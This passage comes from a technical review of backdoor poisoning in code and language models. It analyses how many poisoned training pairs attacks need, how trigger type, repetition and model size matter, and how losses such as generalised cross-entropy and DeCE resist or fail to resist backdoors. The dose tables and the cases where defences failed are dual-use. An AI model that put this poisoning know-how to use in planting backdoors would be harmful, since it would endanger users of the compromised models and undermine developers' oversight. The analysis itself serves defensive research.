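Neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied pre-training while keeping everything else fixed, so their experiments do not test this explanation. Souly and colleagues trained their models from scratch, but their published curves track the backdoor without comparing it with the loss on clean text. Training one code model twice on the same poisoned pairs, once from its pre-trained weights and once from random weights, would test the explanation directly.

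The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues plotted loss, which falls as soon as the unwanted output becomes a little more probable. Yang and colleagues plotted attack success, which requires the model to write the whole unwanted string. Suppose that on triggered inputs the probability of `while` rises from 0.001 to 0.4, but `System` still has 0.55. The loss on `while` drops from 6.9 to 0.9, yet software that picks the most probable token still writes the ordinary repair. The success rate rises sharply once a little more training makes `while` more probable than `System`.

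A steady process could therefore look like a sudden jump. An image classifier also has to rank the attacker's label first before an attack succeeds, but it needs only one label, and that label doesn't start far behind a strongly preferred alternative. The BadNets exception shows that attack success doesn't always track loss, although in that case the attack worked while the training loss stayed high. The evidence on code models lacks measurements of the first unwanted token's probability on triggered inputs, taken every few dozen updates.

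Researchers have tested the effect of the poisoning rate more directly, at least on images. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates. But in a dataset of fixed size, a higher rate also means more poisoned examples, so these tests can't separate the effect of the rate from that of the number. Yang and colleagues themselves expect that a high enough concentration of poison would break the early-learning phase.

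A larger share of poisoned examples does not always help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. The training set contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch and the label 7, and correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model classified only 9.8% of them as 7. When they also trained on 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the poisoned share fell but this figure rose to 60.5%.

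Without the extra clean images, the model could attribute the label 7 either to the patch or to the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The clean images ruled out the second explanation. Clarke and colleagues mostly report results from the end of training, so they don't show how the contrast between patched and clean images affects when the model learns the patch. A lack of contrast is unlikely to explain the delay on Lyra, where at least 95% of the pairs were clean examples of the same task and the model had plenty of contrast from the start.

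Trigger strength doesn't explain the delay either. Li and colleagues found that stronger attacks were learned faster, but they judged strength by the final success rate, which makes the comparison partly circular. Wu and colleagues varied trigger intensity directly and found the same relationship, which is better evidence. But the two triggers in Yang and colleagues' curves, BadPre and DeadCode, were among their most effective. If weak triggers caused the delay, these two should have shown little of it.

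### Defences that depend on the order

Some defences treat examples with unusually low loss as suspicious, which works only if the model learns the poison before the clean data. Even on images, Li and colleagues found that removing low-loss examples early in training did not work. Poisoned images had a low loss on average, but some had a high loss, and several attacks could succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images left. After about 20 epochs, many clean images had a low loss too.

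Their own method therefore holds the training loss near 0.5, so that quickly learned examples stand out, and sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The model has usually learned the backdoor by then, so a second stage makes the model unlearn it. Wu and colleagues tested the selection step on CIFAR-10 with LC, an attack that leaves the labels correct. All 500 selected images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10%, but none were at 5%, where a random selection would have caught about 25.

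A low-loss filter looks even less promising for a fine-tuned code model. At the start of fine-tuning, the pairs with the lowest loss are probably those whose targets the model can copy from the input or has already learned in pre-training. The poisoned pairs may join them after the jump, but by then many clean pairs also have low loss.

Filtering out high-loss pairs makes more sense when the model learns the backdoor late, but it has to happen before the jump. On Lyra, that could mean within the first three epochs, or about 400 updates. Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a pair also hides the wrong ones, as it did for the noisy timeout pair. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the loop adds only 0.055 to the mean loss over 156 tokens. An unusual but correct repair could easily have a higher mean loss.

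Looking for the least probable token in each pair would make the loop easier to spot, but it would also flag many tokens that fix real bugs. The defender could then check whether the same improbable token recurs across pairs. After the jump, a high-loss filter would do harm, because it would remove difficult clean pairs and increase the share of poison in the remaining data.

Another problem with stopping early is knowing when to stop. If validation BLEU is flat before, during and after the jump, it gives no warning. Choosing the checkpoint with the best BLEU would then be close to choosing at random with respect to the backdoor. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports something similar for image classifiers under an attack that leaves the labels correct. Validation accuracy settled at about 80% at every poisoning level, and the curves were indistinguishable.

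Fixing a short training schedule in advance may not stop a model from learning poisoned pairs. The schedule for Bugs2Fix was already short, yet after two epochs with 1% of pairs poisoned, the DeadCode trigger worked more than 96% of the time on all five models. Moderate-fitting, a defence that limits how closely the model fits its data, follows a similar idea to a short schedule.

Stopping training sooner can also leave a stronger backdoor. In the run by Wang and colleagues, the trigger had lost most of its effect by the tenth epoch. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches.

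## How many poisoned pairs it takes

Papers on poisoning usually report the poisoning rate as a percentage, which hides large differences in the number of poisoned pairs. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, a rate of 1% means 16 pairs in Lyra or Pisces, the small code-generation datasets, and 467 in Bugs2Fix, the Java repair dataset. The training schedules also differ (20 epochs versus two), so neither the rate nor the number of pairs shows how many times the model trained on poisoned pairs.

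| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs | Presentations by the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyra or Pisces | 1% | 16 | 320 |
| Lyra or Pisces | 2% | 32 | 640 |
| Lyra or Pisces | 5% | 80 | 1,600 |
| Bugs2Fix | 0.1% | 47 | 93 |
| Bugs2Fix | 0.5% | 233 | 467 |
| Bugs2Fix | 1% | 467 | 934 |

Yang and colleagues observe that models struggle to learn a trigger from 1% of a small dataset, while 1% of a large one is enough. A simple explanation is that 1% of Bugs2Fix contains 29 times as many poisoned pairs as 1% of Lyra. Even the lowest rate on Bugs2Fix, 0.1%, involves about three times as many poisoned pairs as the lowest rate on Lyra.

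### The same dose in different models

The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for some of the runs on Lyra and Pisces. The trigger is the meaningless word `bb`, inserted once or three times. The third column gives the BLEU score of the same model trained without poison.

| Dataset and trigger | Model | BLEU without poison | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
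| Lyra, one word | CodeBERT | 60.64 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 18.18 |
| Lyra, one word | GraphCodeBERT | 63.02 | 1.82 | 12.12 | 14.55 |
| Lyra, one word | CodeGen | 73.91 | 45.45 | 86.67 | 90.30 |
| Lyra, one word | CodeT5 | 75.33 | 58.18 | 92.12 | 96.97 |
| Lyra, one word | CodeT5+ | 76.08 | 61.82 | 90.91 | 97.58 |
| Lyra, three words | CodeBERT | 60.64 | 15.76 | 5.45 | 56.97 |
| Pisces, three words | GraphCodeBERT | 57.52 | 63.96 | 37.06 | 37.56 |

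The number of poisoned pairs an attack needs depends on the model. With 16 pairs and a single trigger word, the attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on CodeT5+ and 1.2% of the time on CodeBERT. With 80 pairs, the rates rose to 97.6% and 18.2%.

In the last two rows, attack success falls as the number of poisoned pairs rises. These drops look too large to be explained by the small test sets. Lyra has 200 test examples, but most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/165, so the calculation apparently used only 165 of them. One output would then change the rate by 0.6 percentage points, and CodeBERT's fall from 15.76% to 5.45% would be a drop from 26 successes to 9.

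A more likely explanation is that some of the training runs went badly. When CodeBERT's attack success fell, its clean BLEU also dropped, from 60.25 with 16 poisoned pairs to 48.48 with 32. GraphCodeBERT's BLEU on Pisces fell from 57.11 to 47.74 over the same increase. A model that has failed to learn its ordinary task may well fail to learn the backdoor too. With only one random seed, we can't tell whether a second run with 32 pairs would have given the same result, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean very little.

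### Whether better models are easier to poison

Yang and colleagues suggest that models that do better on clean data are more vulnerable to backdoors. With 16 pairs and one trigger word, the five models on Lyra rank in the same order by clean BLEU and by attack success. On Pisces the two orders almost match, with the two weakest models tied at zero.

On Bugs2Fix the pattern disappears. The next table shows attack success with a fixed method name as the trigger.

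| Model | BLEU without poison | 47 pairs | 233 pairs | 467 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 72.52 | 71.40 | 90.73 | 88.80 |
| CodeBERT | 72.20 | 61.11 | 86.97 | 90.97 |
| CodeT5 | 71.54 | 0.04 | 99.24 | 99.47 |
| CodeT5+ | 69.46 | 0.95 | 98.75 | 97.81 |
| CodeGen | 69.34 | 88.52 | 93.13 | 97.95 |

CodeGen has the lowest clean score and was the easiest to poison with 47 pairs. CodeT5 scored more than two points higher and barely responded to the trigger. (BLEU is also a weak measure of ability on this dataset.)

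Other differences between the models could also explain the Lyra results, even if ability and vulnerability are unrelated. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoders, which learn to read code in pre-training but not to write it token by token. To generate code with them, researchers normally add a decoder network that starts from random weights, whereas the other three models have already learned to write code. With Lyra's 1,600 training pairs, an untrained decoder has trouble learning even the ordinary task, which would lower both clean BLEU and attack success. Bugs2Fix has 29 times as many pairs, and the two encoders are about as easy to poison on it as the other models.

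Comparing five different models can't distinguish between these possibilities. A better test would be to vary how well one model does on clean data, for instance by changing the amount of clean pre-training, and then train every version on the same poisoned pairs.

### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Souly and colleagues did much more to isolate the effect of the number of poisoned examples. Their gibberish experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

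Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the backdoor, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy and is high for gibberish. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016%, a share more than 20 times smaller, for the 13-billion-parameter model.

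The term "near-constant" in the paper's title is fair, but the charts published by Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, show some variation. With 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and finished with an increase of about 240, while the others finished between roughly 400 and 520. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond after 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after 150 to 250. The attack with 100 documents failed because training ended just before the larger models would have started to learn the backdoor.

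### Doses in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to how developers train code models on pairs. They taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. The training sets held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions, and the model saw each one once. At all three sizes, attack success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those examples made up 5 to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

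They also fitted a formula to these results, in which n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR}=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For a given success rate, the number of poisoned pairs required (β) grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training set size (n). Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%. The formula is more useful for predicting this trend than for predicting the actual number of pairs. With the printed coefficients, it gives 32 to 37 pairs for 80% success, while the experiments needed 50 to 90, perhaps because the coefficients were rounded.

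In another experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset to as many as 100,000 examples again made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. This result is less general than it looks, because every dataset contained equal numbers of refusals of harmful requests and poisoned answers to them, with harmless material making up the rest. The clean examples most relevant to the backdoor therefore never outnumbered the poisoned ones. The German experiment doesn't have this weakness, since its clean and poisoned questions were of the same kind.

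The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the training settings. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. For Llama, the order of the data mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, the attack needed about 100 of them, and 20 were not enough. But 20 placed at the beginning still had some effect after the clean training that followed. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

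### Why the number can matter more than the percentage

The number of poisoned pairs needed depends little on the size of the dataset, partly because clean pairs, which lack the trigger, have almost no effect on what the model learns about it. Suppose that each presentation of a poisoned pair raises the logit of `while` on triggered inputs by 0.1 × (1 − p), where p is the model's current probability of `while` on those inputs. If p starts at 0.001, it takes about 80 presentations to reach one half. This calculation doesn't involve the number of clean pairs, so the result is the same for a dataset of 1,000 pairs or 100,000.

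This simplification implies that a learning rate 16 times lower would require 16 times as many poisoned examples, but in the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment the number rose only by a factor of 4.5. Later clean training can also weaken a backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor at three different points in pre-training, each version learned it after about four batches made up entirely of poisoned text, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on.

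Those four batches contained roughly 4,000 poisoned sequences, far more than the 250 documents that were enough in the gibberish experiment. The two backdoors differ, but the contrast fits the researchers' hypothesis about successive updates, since a whole batch produces only one update.

The percentage should matter more when clean pairs contradict the poisoned ones. Suppose triggerless poison attaches insecure code to a certain kind of request. If 20 of the 40 requests of that kind in the training set have insecure targets, the model should give the insecure version a probability of about one half. If 20 of 4,000 do, the probability should be only 0.5%. The relevant percentage is the share among similar requests, which may be very different from the poisoning rate of the whole dataset.

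### Poison that protects a dataset

Some dataset owners might want to poison their own code so that people can read and run it but gain nothing by training a model on it. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a tool for this called FunPoison, which adds short fragments to a program without changing its behaviour. The fragments are meant to make a model trained on the code worse at programming in general, so there is no trigger.

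Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, an open code model, for two epochs on 100,000 Java functions. They measured Pass@1, the share of programming tasks the model solves on its first attempt. For comparison, they put the same fragments into parts of the functions that never run.

| Training data | Poisoned share | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0.31 |
| Clean functions | 0% | 0.38 |
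| FunPoison | 10% | 0.20 |
| Same fragments in code that never runs | 10% | 0.38 |
| Same fragments in code that never runs | 100% | 0.35 |

Poisoning 10% of the data more than cancelled the benefit of fine-tuning, but that was 10,000 functions and 20,000 presentations, hundreds of times as many as the German backdoor needed. Xiao and colleagues reported clear damage from 10% upwards and tested nothing between 1% and 10%, so the smallest number of poisoned functions that does damage could be well below 10,000. The benchmark is also small, with 164 tasks, and the drop from 0.31 to 0.20 represents about 18 of them.

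The amount of poison needed also depends on what it contains. CoProtector, an earlier tool for the same purpose, alters functions in four ways. In these tests, three of them did noticeable harm only when applied to the whole dataset, and the fourth had no significant effect at any poisoning rate.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the fragments do damage because they sit in code that runs. But fine-tuning never runs the code, and the loss treats the fragments as tokens to predict whether or not the code around them would run. The condition in front of the code that never runs may instead act as a cue, so the model can learn to write the fragments only after such a condition, where they do no harm.

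With 10% of the data poisoned, 435 of 820 generated programs contained code resembling part of the inserted fragments, and 415 of those failed their tests. If the model had matched the frequencies in its training data, far fewer than half of its outputs should have contained such code. Some matches may be ordinary Java, and counting similar matches in the output of a model trained on clean data would show how many. The remaining 385 programs failed about 63% of the time, close to the 62% for a model trained on clean data. This suggests that poisoning mostly damaged the outputs that contained the fragments, rather than causing a general loss of programming ability.

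The effect was smaller in a larger model. At a poisoning rate of 10%, CodeLlama-7B scored 0.23, compared with 0.31 after clean fine-tuning. It lost 8 points, while DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B lost 18. Size may not be the reason, because the two models come from different developers and were trained differently.

### How far the 250 documents apply to code

Gibberish is an unusually easy target because any random tokens count as a success, while an unwanted database query has to be a particular piece of code in a suitable place. Anthropic says the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pre-training, whereas attacks that produce vulnerable code can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning. It adds that the pattern may not hold for more complex behaviours such as backdoors in code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve.

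A poisoned document also differs from a training pair in how many improbable tokens it contains. Each document had 400 to 900 random tokens, nearly all of them improbable, so it made hundreds of large gradient contributions in the same direction. A poisoned repair pair has perhaps one very improbable token, the `while` that starts the loop. Still, 47 pairs, far fewer than this difference might suggest, were enough for the declaration trigger to work more than 86% of the time on three of Yang and colleagues' five models. Fine-tuned models can already write a loop, which probably makes up for much of the difference.

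The unwanted outputs in those experiments were also simple, since each model only had to add the same piece of code every time. Experiments with more varied outputs have used far more data. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting style of a developer's Python code as the trigger and a type of security weakness as the unwanted output. Its training sets ranged from 13,638 to 32,706 samples per weakness. The highest success rate, 95%, came from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 19,846 samples.

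We can infer little from these figures about the minimum number of poisoned pairs needed. Tran and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model and then publishes it, so the attacker has no reason to use less data. The training sets also include benign examples that teach the model when to behave normally. Nobody seems to have repeated the 250-document experiment with a realistic code vulnerability, holding the number of poisoned examples fixed while increasing the amount of clean code.

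### Repetition and model size

Showing a model 20 different poisoned pairs once each probably teaches it something different from showing it one pair 20 times. When a single method is repeated, its variable names and calls predict the infinite loop as well as the trigger does, so the model should tend to memorise the pair. With 20 different methods, the trigger is the only feature they all share, so the model should tend to learn the rule that the trigger leads to an infinite loop.

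Existing results are consistent with this but don't test it directly. In the extraction experiments by Salerno and colleagues, StarCoder2 reproduced far more of the files that occurred several times in its fine-tuning data. In the CodeT5+ run by Wang and colleagues, a backdoor learned from five pairs faded as the model kept training on the same five. The German backdoor didn't need any repetition.

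Yang and colleagues' results can't separate the effect of the number of distinct poisoned pairs from that of the total number of times they are shown, because every run on a given dataset used the same number of epochs. An experiment could keep the total at 320 and vary the number of distinct pairs, for example 16 pairs shown 20 times each, 80 shown four times each and 320 shown once each. The clean data would need to stay the same in every run.

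Model size seems to matter less than one might expect. On Lyra, Yang and colleagues' two 220-million-parameter models were easier to poison with a single trigger word than CodeGen, their largest model at 350 million parameters. In pre-training, Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference over a twentyfold range. Their larger models also trained on more clean text, so a greater ability to learn from few examples could have offset the greater dilution of the poison. This is less likely because, in runs with the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents when the amount of clean text varied fourfold and model size stayed fixed.

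Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger models more susceptible to poisoning, and they consider their own results compatible with it. A large model that needs the same number of poisoned documents as a small one is easier to poison in one practical sense, because its bigger training set offers more places to put them.

### How consistent the trigger is

Fendley and colleagues distinguish concrete triggers, which make a fixed change to the text, from meta-triggers, which give it a more abstract property such as a certain sentence structure. With 47 poisoned pairs, attacks on CodeT5 succeeded far more often with the fixed declaration than with AFRAIDOOR's varying variable names. The table extends this comparison to the other models and numbers of poisoned pairs, with attack success rates in per cent.

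| Model | Fixed, 47 pairs | Varying, 47 pairs | Fixed, 233 pairs | Varying, 233 pairs | Fixed, 467 pairs | Varying, 467 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 47.01 | 32.52 | 91.76 | 66.20 | 96.72 | 90.82 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 21.00 | 20.85 | 96.31 | 60.28 | 96.80 | 89.56 |
| CodeGen | 86.48 | 68.42 | 97.63 | 88.82 | 96.61 | 92.85 |
| CodeT5 | 91.12 | 5.52 | 99.03 | 80.82 | 98.82 | 95.62 |
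| CodeT5+ | 86.58 | 5.52 | 99.16 | 85.24 | 97.44 | 96.80 |

The varying trigger did worse in every comparison, but the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. With 233 pairs the gap ranged from 9 to 36 points, and with 467 it was never more than about 7. A less consistent trigger seems to increase the number of pairs needed without preventing the model from learning the backdoor.

Attacks also succeed more often when the trigger is more noticeable. On Lyra, with 16 poisoned pairs, inserting the trigger word three times instead of once raised attack success on all five models, including from 1.8% to 29.7% on GraphCodeBERT. With 47 pairs, the fixed method name failed almost completely on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ but worked at least 61% of the time on the other three models. With 233 pairs, it worked about 99% of the time on CodeT5 and CodeT5+. The early failure is harder to explain, but because these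 two models are closely related, the cause is probably something in their design or pre-training rather than an unlucky run.

By contrast, Tran and colleagues found that fixed triggers succeeded less often than triggers based on formatting style, and more often led to vulnerable code when the trigger was absent. But their training procedure first teaches the model to recognise styles, which may remove much of the disadvantage of an abstract trigger.

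## Changing the loss and the training schedule

A developer who cannot tell which pairs are poisoned can try to make them harder to learn by changing the loss or training less. Most of these methods come from research on noisy labels, where the wrong labels share no trigger.

### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu wanted a compromise between cross-entropy, which trains quickly but fits wrong labels, and mean absolute error, which resists wrong labels but trains badly. On clean photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), a network trained with mean absolute error never got above 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 epochs. With cross-entropy it had reached 39.92% after seven. Their loss is

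$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

where p is again the probability of the target. At q = 1 this is 1 − p, which is mean absolute error up to a constant factor. As q approaches zero, it turns into −log p, ordinary cross-entropy.

The slope in p is −p^(q−1). Multiplying it by the softmax slope, p(1 − p), gives the push on the target's logit:

$$p^{q-1}\times p(1-p)=p^{q}(1-p)$$

This is cross-entropy's push, 1 − p, multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used in most experiments, a target at p = 0.001 gets a push of 0.008 instead of 0.999, and a target at p = 0.9 gets 0.093 instead of 0.1. The push is strongest at p = 0.41 and weakens as p moves away from that value in either direction.

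That reverses the balance in the earlier batch of 100 pairs, where one pair wrongly had `while` as its target and the model gave `while` a probability of 0.001 on every pair. Under cross-entropy, the wrong pair pushed the probability of `while` up about ten times as hard as the other 99 together pushed it down. Under generalised cross-entropy, the 99 together push it down about 12 times as hard as the wrong pair pushes it up, so a model that can't distinguish the wrong pair from the others will leave `while` improbable.

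With a trigger, the clean pairs no longer keep the probability of `while` low on triggered inputs. The poisoned pairs still push its logit up, but weakly, so the probability rises more slowly. In the rough model used earlier, each presentation of a poisoned pair raised the logit by a tenth of the push, and the probability took about 80 presentations to rise from 0.001 to one half. With generalised cross-entropy, it takes about 1,800.

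The starting probability also matters much more under generalised cross-entropy. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the number of presentations needed from 1,800 to about 390, compared with a drop from 80 to 56 under cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues' heaviest poisoning involved 934 presentations on Bugs2Fix and 1,600 on Lyra, so on these figures generalised cross-entropy might hold off a backdoor until training ended, or might fall just short.

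Zhang and Sabuncu do prove a guarantee for errors spread evenly over all the wrong classes. With c classes and a share η of wrong labels, the best model for the noisy data has an average loss on clean data that exceeds the lowest possible by at most

$$\frac{\eta\,(c^{1-q}-1)}{q\,(c-1-\eta c)}$$

For ten classes, 40% noise and q = 0.7, the bound is 0.11, compared with a largest possible loss of 1.43. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens with 1% noise, it is about 0.00001. So in theory, wrong tokens hardly matter if they are scattered evenly over the vocabulary. Poisoned targets are not scattered, because they all repeat the same wrong tokens.

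In Zhang and Sabuncu's image experiments, with 40% of CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, accuracy was 87.1% under the new loss, compared with 81.9% under cross-entropy. When the errors followed a fixed pattern, such as labelling birds as aeroplanes, the new loss lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7% at the same noise setting. They suspect that the network became confident in the wrong labels because the confused classes look alike. On CIFAR-100, however, the new loss raised accuracy with patterned errors from 42.7% to 47.2%.

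A truncated version of the loss has zero gradient for targets to which the model assigns a probability below 0.5. It did better on the patterned CIFAR-10 errors, with 82.3% accuracy. But the first 40 epochs had to include every example, because at the start of training nearly every correct label is below the threshold too.

### How DeCE works

Yang and colleagues designed their own loss for code models, DeCE, short for deceptive cross-entropy. It changes both of the quantities that cross-entropy compares.

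The first step is label smoothing. Ordinary training treats the target token as having probability 1 and every other token as having 0. DeCE moves a small share ε of that probability to the whole vocabulary:

$$y' = (1-\varepsilon)\,y+\frac{\varepsilon}{V}$$

where y is 1 for the target and 0 for the rest, and V is the size of the vocabulary. With ε = 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, the target gets 0.900002 and each other token gets 0.000002.

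In the second step, DeCE blends the model's prediction with this smoothed label:

$$p' = \alpha^{e}\,p+(1-\alpha^{e})\,y'$$

where e is the epoch and α is slightly below 1, for example 0.99. The loss is then the cross-entropy between y′ and p′. In effect, the loss behaves as though the model had already given the target part of the probability it should have, and this free part grows with every epoch.

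Without the smoothing, and writing a for α^e, the loss for one token is −log(ap + 1 − a). Its slope in p and its push on the logit are

$$\frac{dL}{dp}=-\frac{a}{ap+1-a},\qquad \text{push}=\frac{a\,p\,(1-p)}{ap+1-a}$$

As p approaches 0, the size of the slope approaches a/(1 − a) instead of infinity. With α = 0.99, this limit is 99 in epoch 1, 49 in epoch 2 and 4.5 in epoch 20. The table compares the resulting push with that of the other losses.

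| Target's probability | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | DeCE, epoch 1 | DeCE, epoch 2 | DeCE, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 0.080 |

Even a limit as high as 99 cuts the push at p = 0.001 to less than a tenth of its value under cross-entropy. DeCE helps by letting the push on the logit fade for improbable targets. As argued earlier, that push was already finite under cross-entropy.

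If the first epoch counted as 0 rather than 1, a would be 1 and the whole first epoch, which is half of the training on Bugs2Fix, would use ordinary cross-entropy apart from the smoothing. The GitHub account NTDXYG published the code for the loss in *DeCE*, with a usage example that adds one to the epoch counter. The example doesn't show the training loop that sets the counter, but if the counter starts at 0, as is usual in Python, the first epoch uses α to the power of 1, as in the table.

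The code also differs slightly from the formula. It spreads ε only over tokens other than the target, and it treats any probability below one in ten million as that value. When the target's probability is below this floor, its own term in the loss does not help raise it.

### Five losses and schedules compared

Yang and colleagues compared DeCE with generalised cross-entropy and two other training methods. In-trust loss gives less weight to doubtful samples. Moderate-fitting reduces the model's capacity, the number of epochs or the learning rate so that the model fits its training data less closely.

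The next table gives clean BLEU followed by attack success in per cent, averaged over the three datasets. On Lyra and Pisces, the trigger was the repeated word and 5% of pairs were poisoned. On Bugs2Fix, the trigger was the `int VAR = 0;` declaration and 1% of pairs were poisoned.

| Model | Cross-entropy | In-trust | Moderate-fitting | Generalised | DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.1 / 80.3 | 51.2 / 39.2 | 39.5 / 6.6 | 61.5 / 0.0 | 62.2 / 0.0 |
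| GraphCodeBERT | 59.8 / 71.9 | 52.3 / 48.3 | 42.5 / 4.6 | 56.6 / 0.6 | 60.4 / 0.0 |
| CodeGen | 69.1 / 96.1 | 68.9 / 95.1 | 66.7 / 59.1 | 67.9 / 5.7 | 68.8 / 0.0 |
| CodeT5 | 68.4 / 98.5 | 70.4 / 99.1 | 67.5 / 31.2 | 64.4 / 30.4 | 69.0 / 0.02 |
| CodeT5+ | 68.4 / 97.8 | 69.6 / 99.1 | 68.6 / 70.7 | 70.4 / 32.1 | 70.4 / 0.02 |

In-trust loss did not protect the three stronger models, on which attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time across all six triggers. It lowered attack success on the two encoders, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, mainly on the small datasets, but often with a large loss in ordinary performance. On Lyra, with the repeated word as the trigger, CodeBERT's attack success fell from 57.0% to 9.1% while its BLEU fell from 56.0 to 40.5. Yang and colleagues attribute this to misjudged trust in clean samples. Attack success may have fallen simply because the model failed to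 learn the ordinary task and the backdoor alike.

In 43 of the 45 main tests of DeCE (five models, three datasets, three triggers each), the attack never succeeded. In the other two, it succeeded 0.05% of the time, or on about three methods in 5,835.

It had drawbacks in some cases, most clearly for CodeT5 on Lyra with a single trigger word. CodeBLEU is a version of BLEU that also takes syntax and program structure into account.

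| Training method | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 74.7 | 80.0 | 97.0% |
| In-trust | 75.0 | 79.9 | 99.4% |
| Moderate-fitting | 68.2 | 71.5 | 0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 57.0 | 52.0 | 0% |
| DeCE | 71.7 | 73.6 | 0% |

DeCE lowered BLEU by 3 points but CodeBLEU by more than 6, so the BLEU figure may understate the damage. Generalised cross-entropy did far worse with CodeT5. Strangely, its BLEU on the same data was 18 points higher (75.2) with CodeT5+, a closely related model of the same size. That gap is hard to interpret from one random seed, though CodeT5's score was also low with the other two triggers (58.7 and 68.2).

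The paper includes no DeCE model trained on clean data, so it doesn't directly measure how much the loss lowers performance when there is no poison. The apparent gains are also hard to interpret. On Pisces with the single trigger word, GraphCodeBERT scored 53.5 with DeCE and 44.5 with cross-entropy. But the same model scored 57.5 without any poison, so the cross-entropy run had probably just gone badly.

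### When generalised cross-entropy failed

If generalised cross-entropy only delays a backdoor, it should fail where the model learns the trigger quickly. The Bugs2Fix results allow a rough check, because attack success with cross-entropy and only 47 poisoned pairs is a fair indication of how quickly a model learns a trigger. Each cell of the next table gives that figure first, then attack success with generalised cross-entropy and 467 poisoned pairs.

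| Model | Fixed method name | Fixed declaration | Varying variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.1 → 0 | 47.0 → 0 | 32.5 → 0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.4 → 0 | 21.0 → 0 | 20.9 → 0 |
| CodeGen | 88.5 → 28.6 | 86.5 → 7.5 | 68.4 → 0 |
| CodeT5 | 0.04 → 0 | 91.1 → 91.0 | 5.5 → 0 |
| CodeT5+ | 0.95 → 0 | 86.6 → 96.3 | 5.5 → 0 |

The loss failed in exactly the four cases where 47 pairs had been enough for more than 86% success under cross-entropy. In the other 11 cases, where 47 pairs had achieved 71% or less, the attack never succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss works less well on decoder-only models such as CodeGen, but that doesn't explain why it failed more badly on CodeT5 and CodeT5+, which are not decoder-only. Speed of learning fits all 15 cases, but this pattern was noticed after the fact in single runs. It needs a proper test, such as training for four epochs instead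 of two and checking whether the attack succeeds in any of the 11 cases where it had failed.

DeCE's success on the same data is harder to explain. Training on Bugs2Fix lasted only two epochs, so the blending had barely begun. At p = 0.001, DeCE's push was about 11 times that of generalised cross-entropy in the first epoch and about six times in the second. Based on the formula, models trained with DeCE should have learned the declaration backdoor sooner. But attack success was 0.05% on both CodeT5 and CodeT5+, compared with 91% and 96%.

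The comparison depends on q, whose value the paper doesn't give. A smaller q would make generalised cross-entropy more like ordinary cross-entropy and could explain its failures. DeCE would have the weaker push at p = 0.001 in the first epoch only if q were below about 0.35, half the value Zhang and Sabuncu chose.

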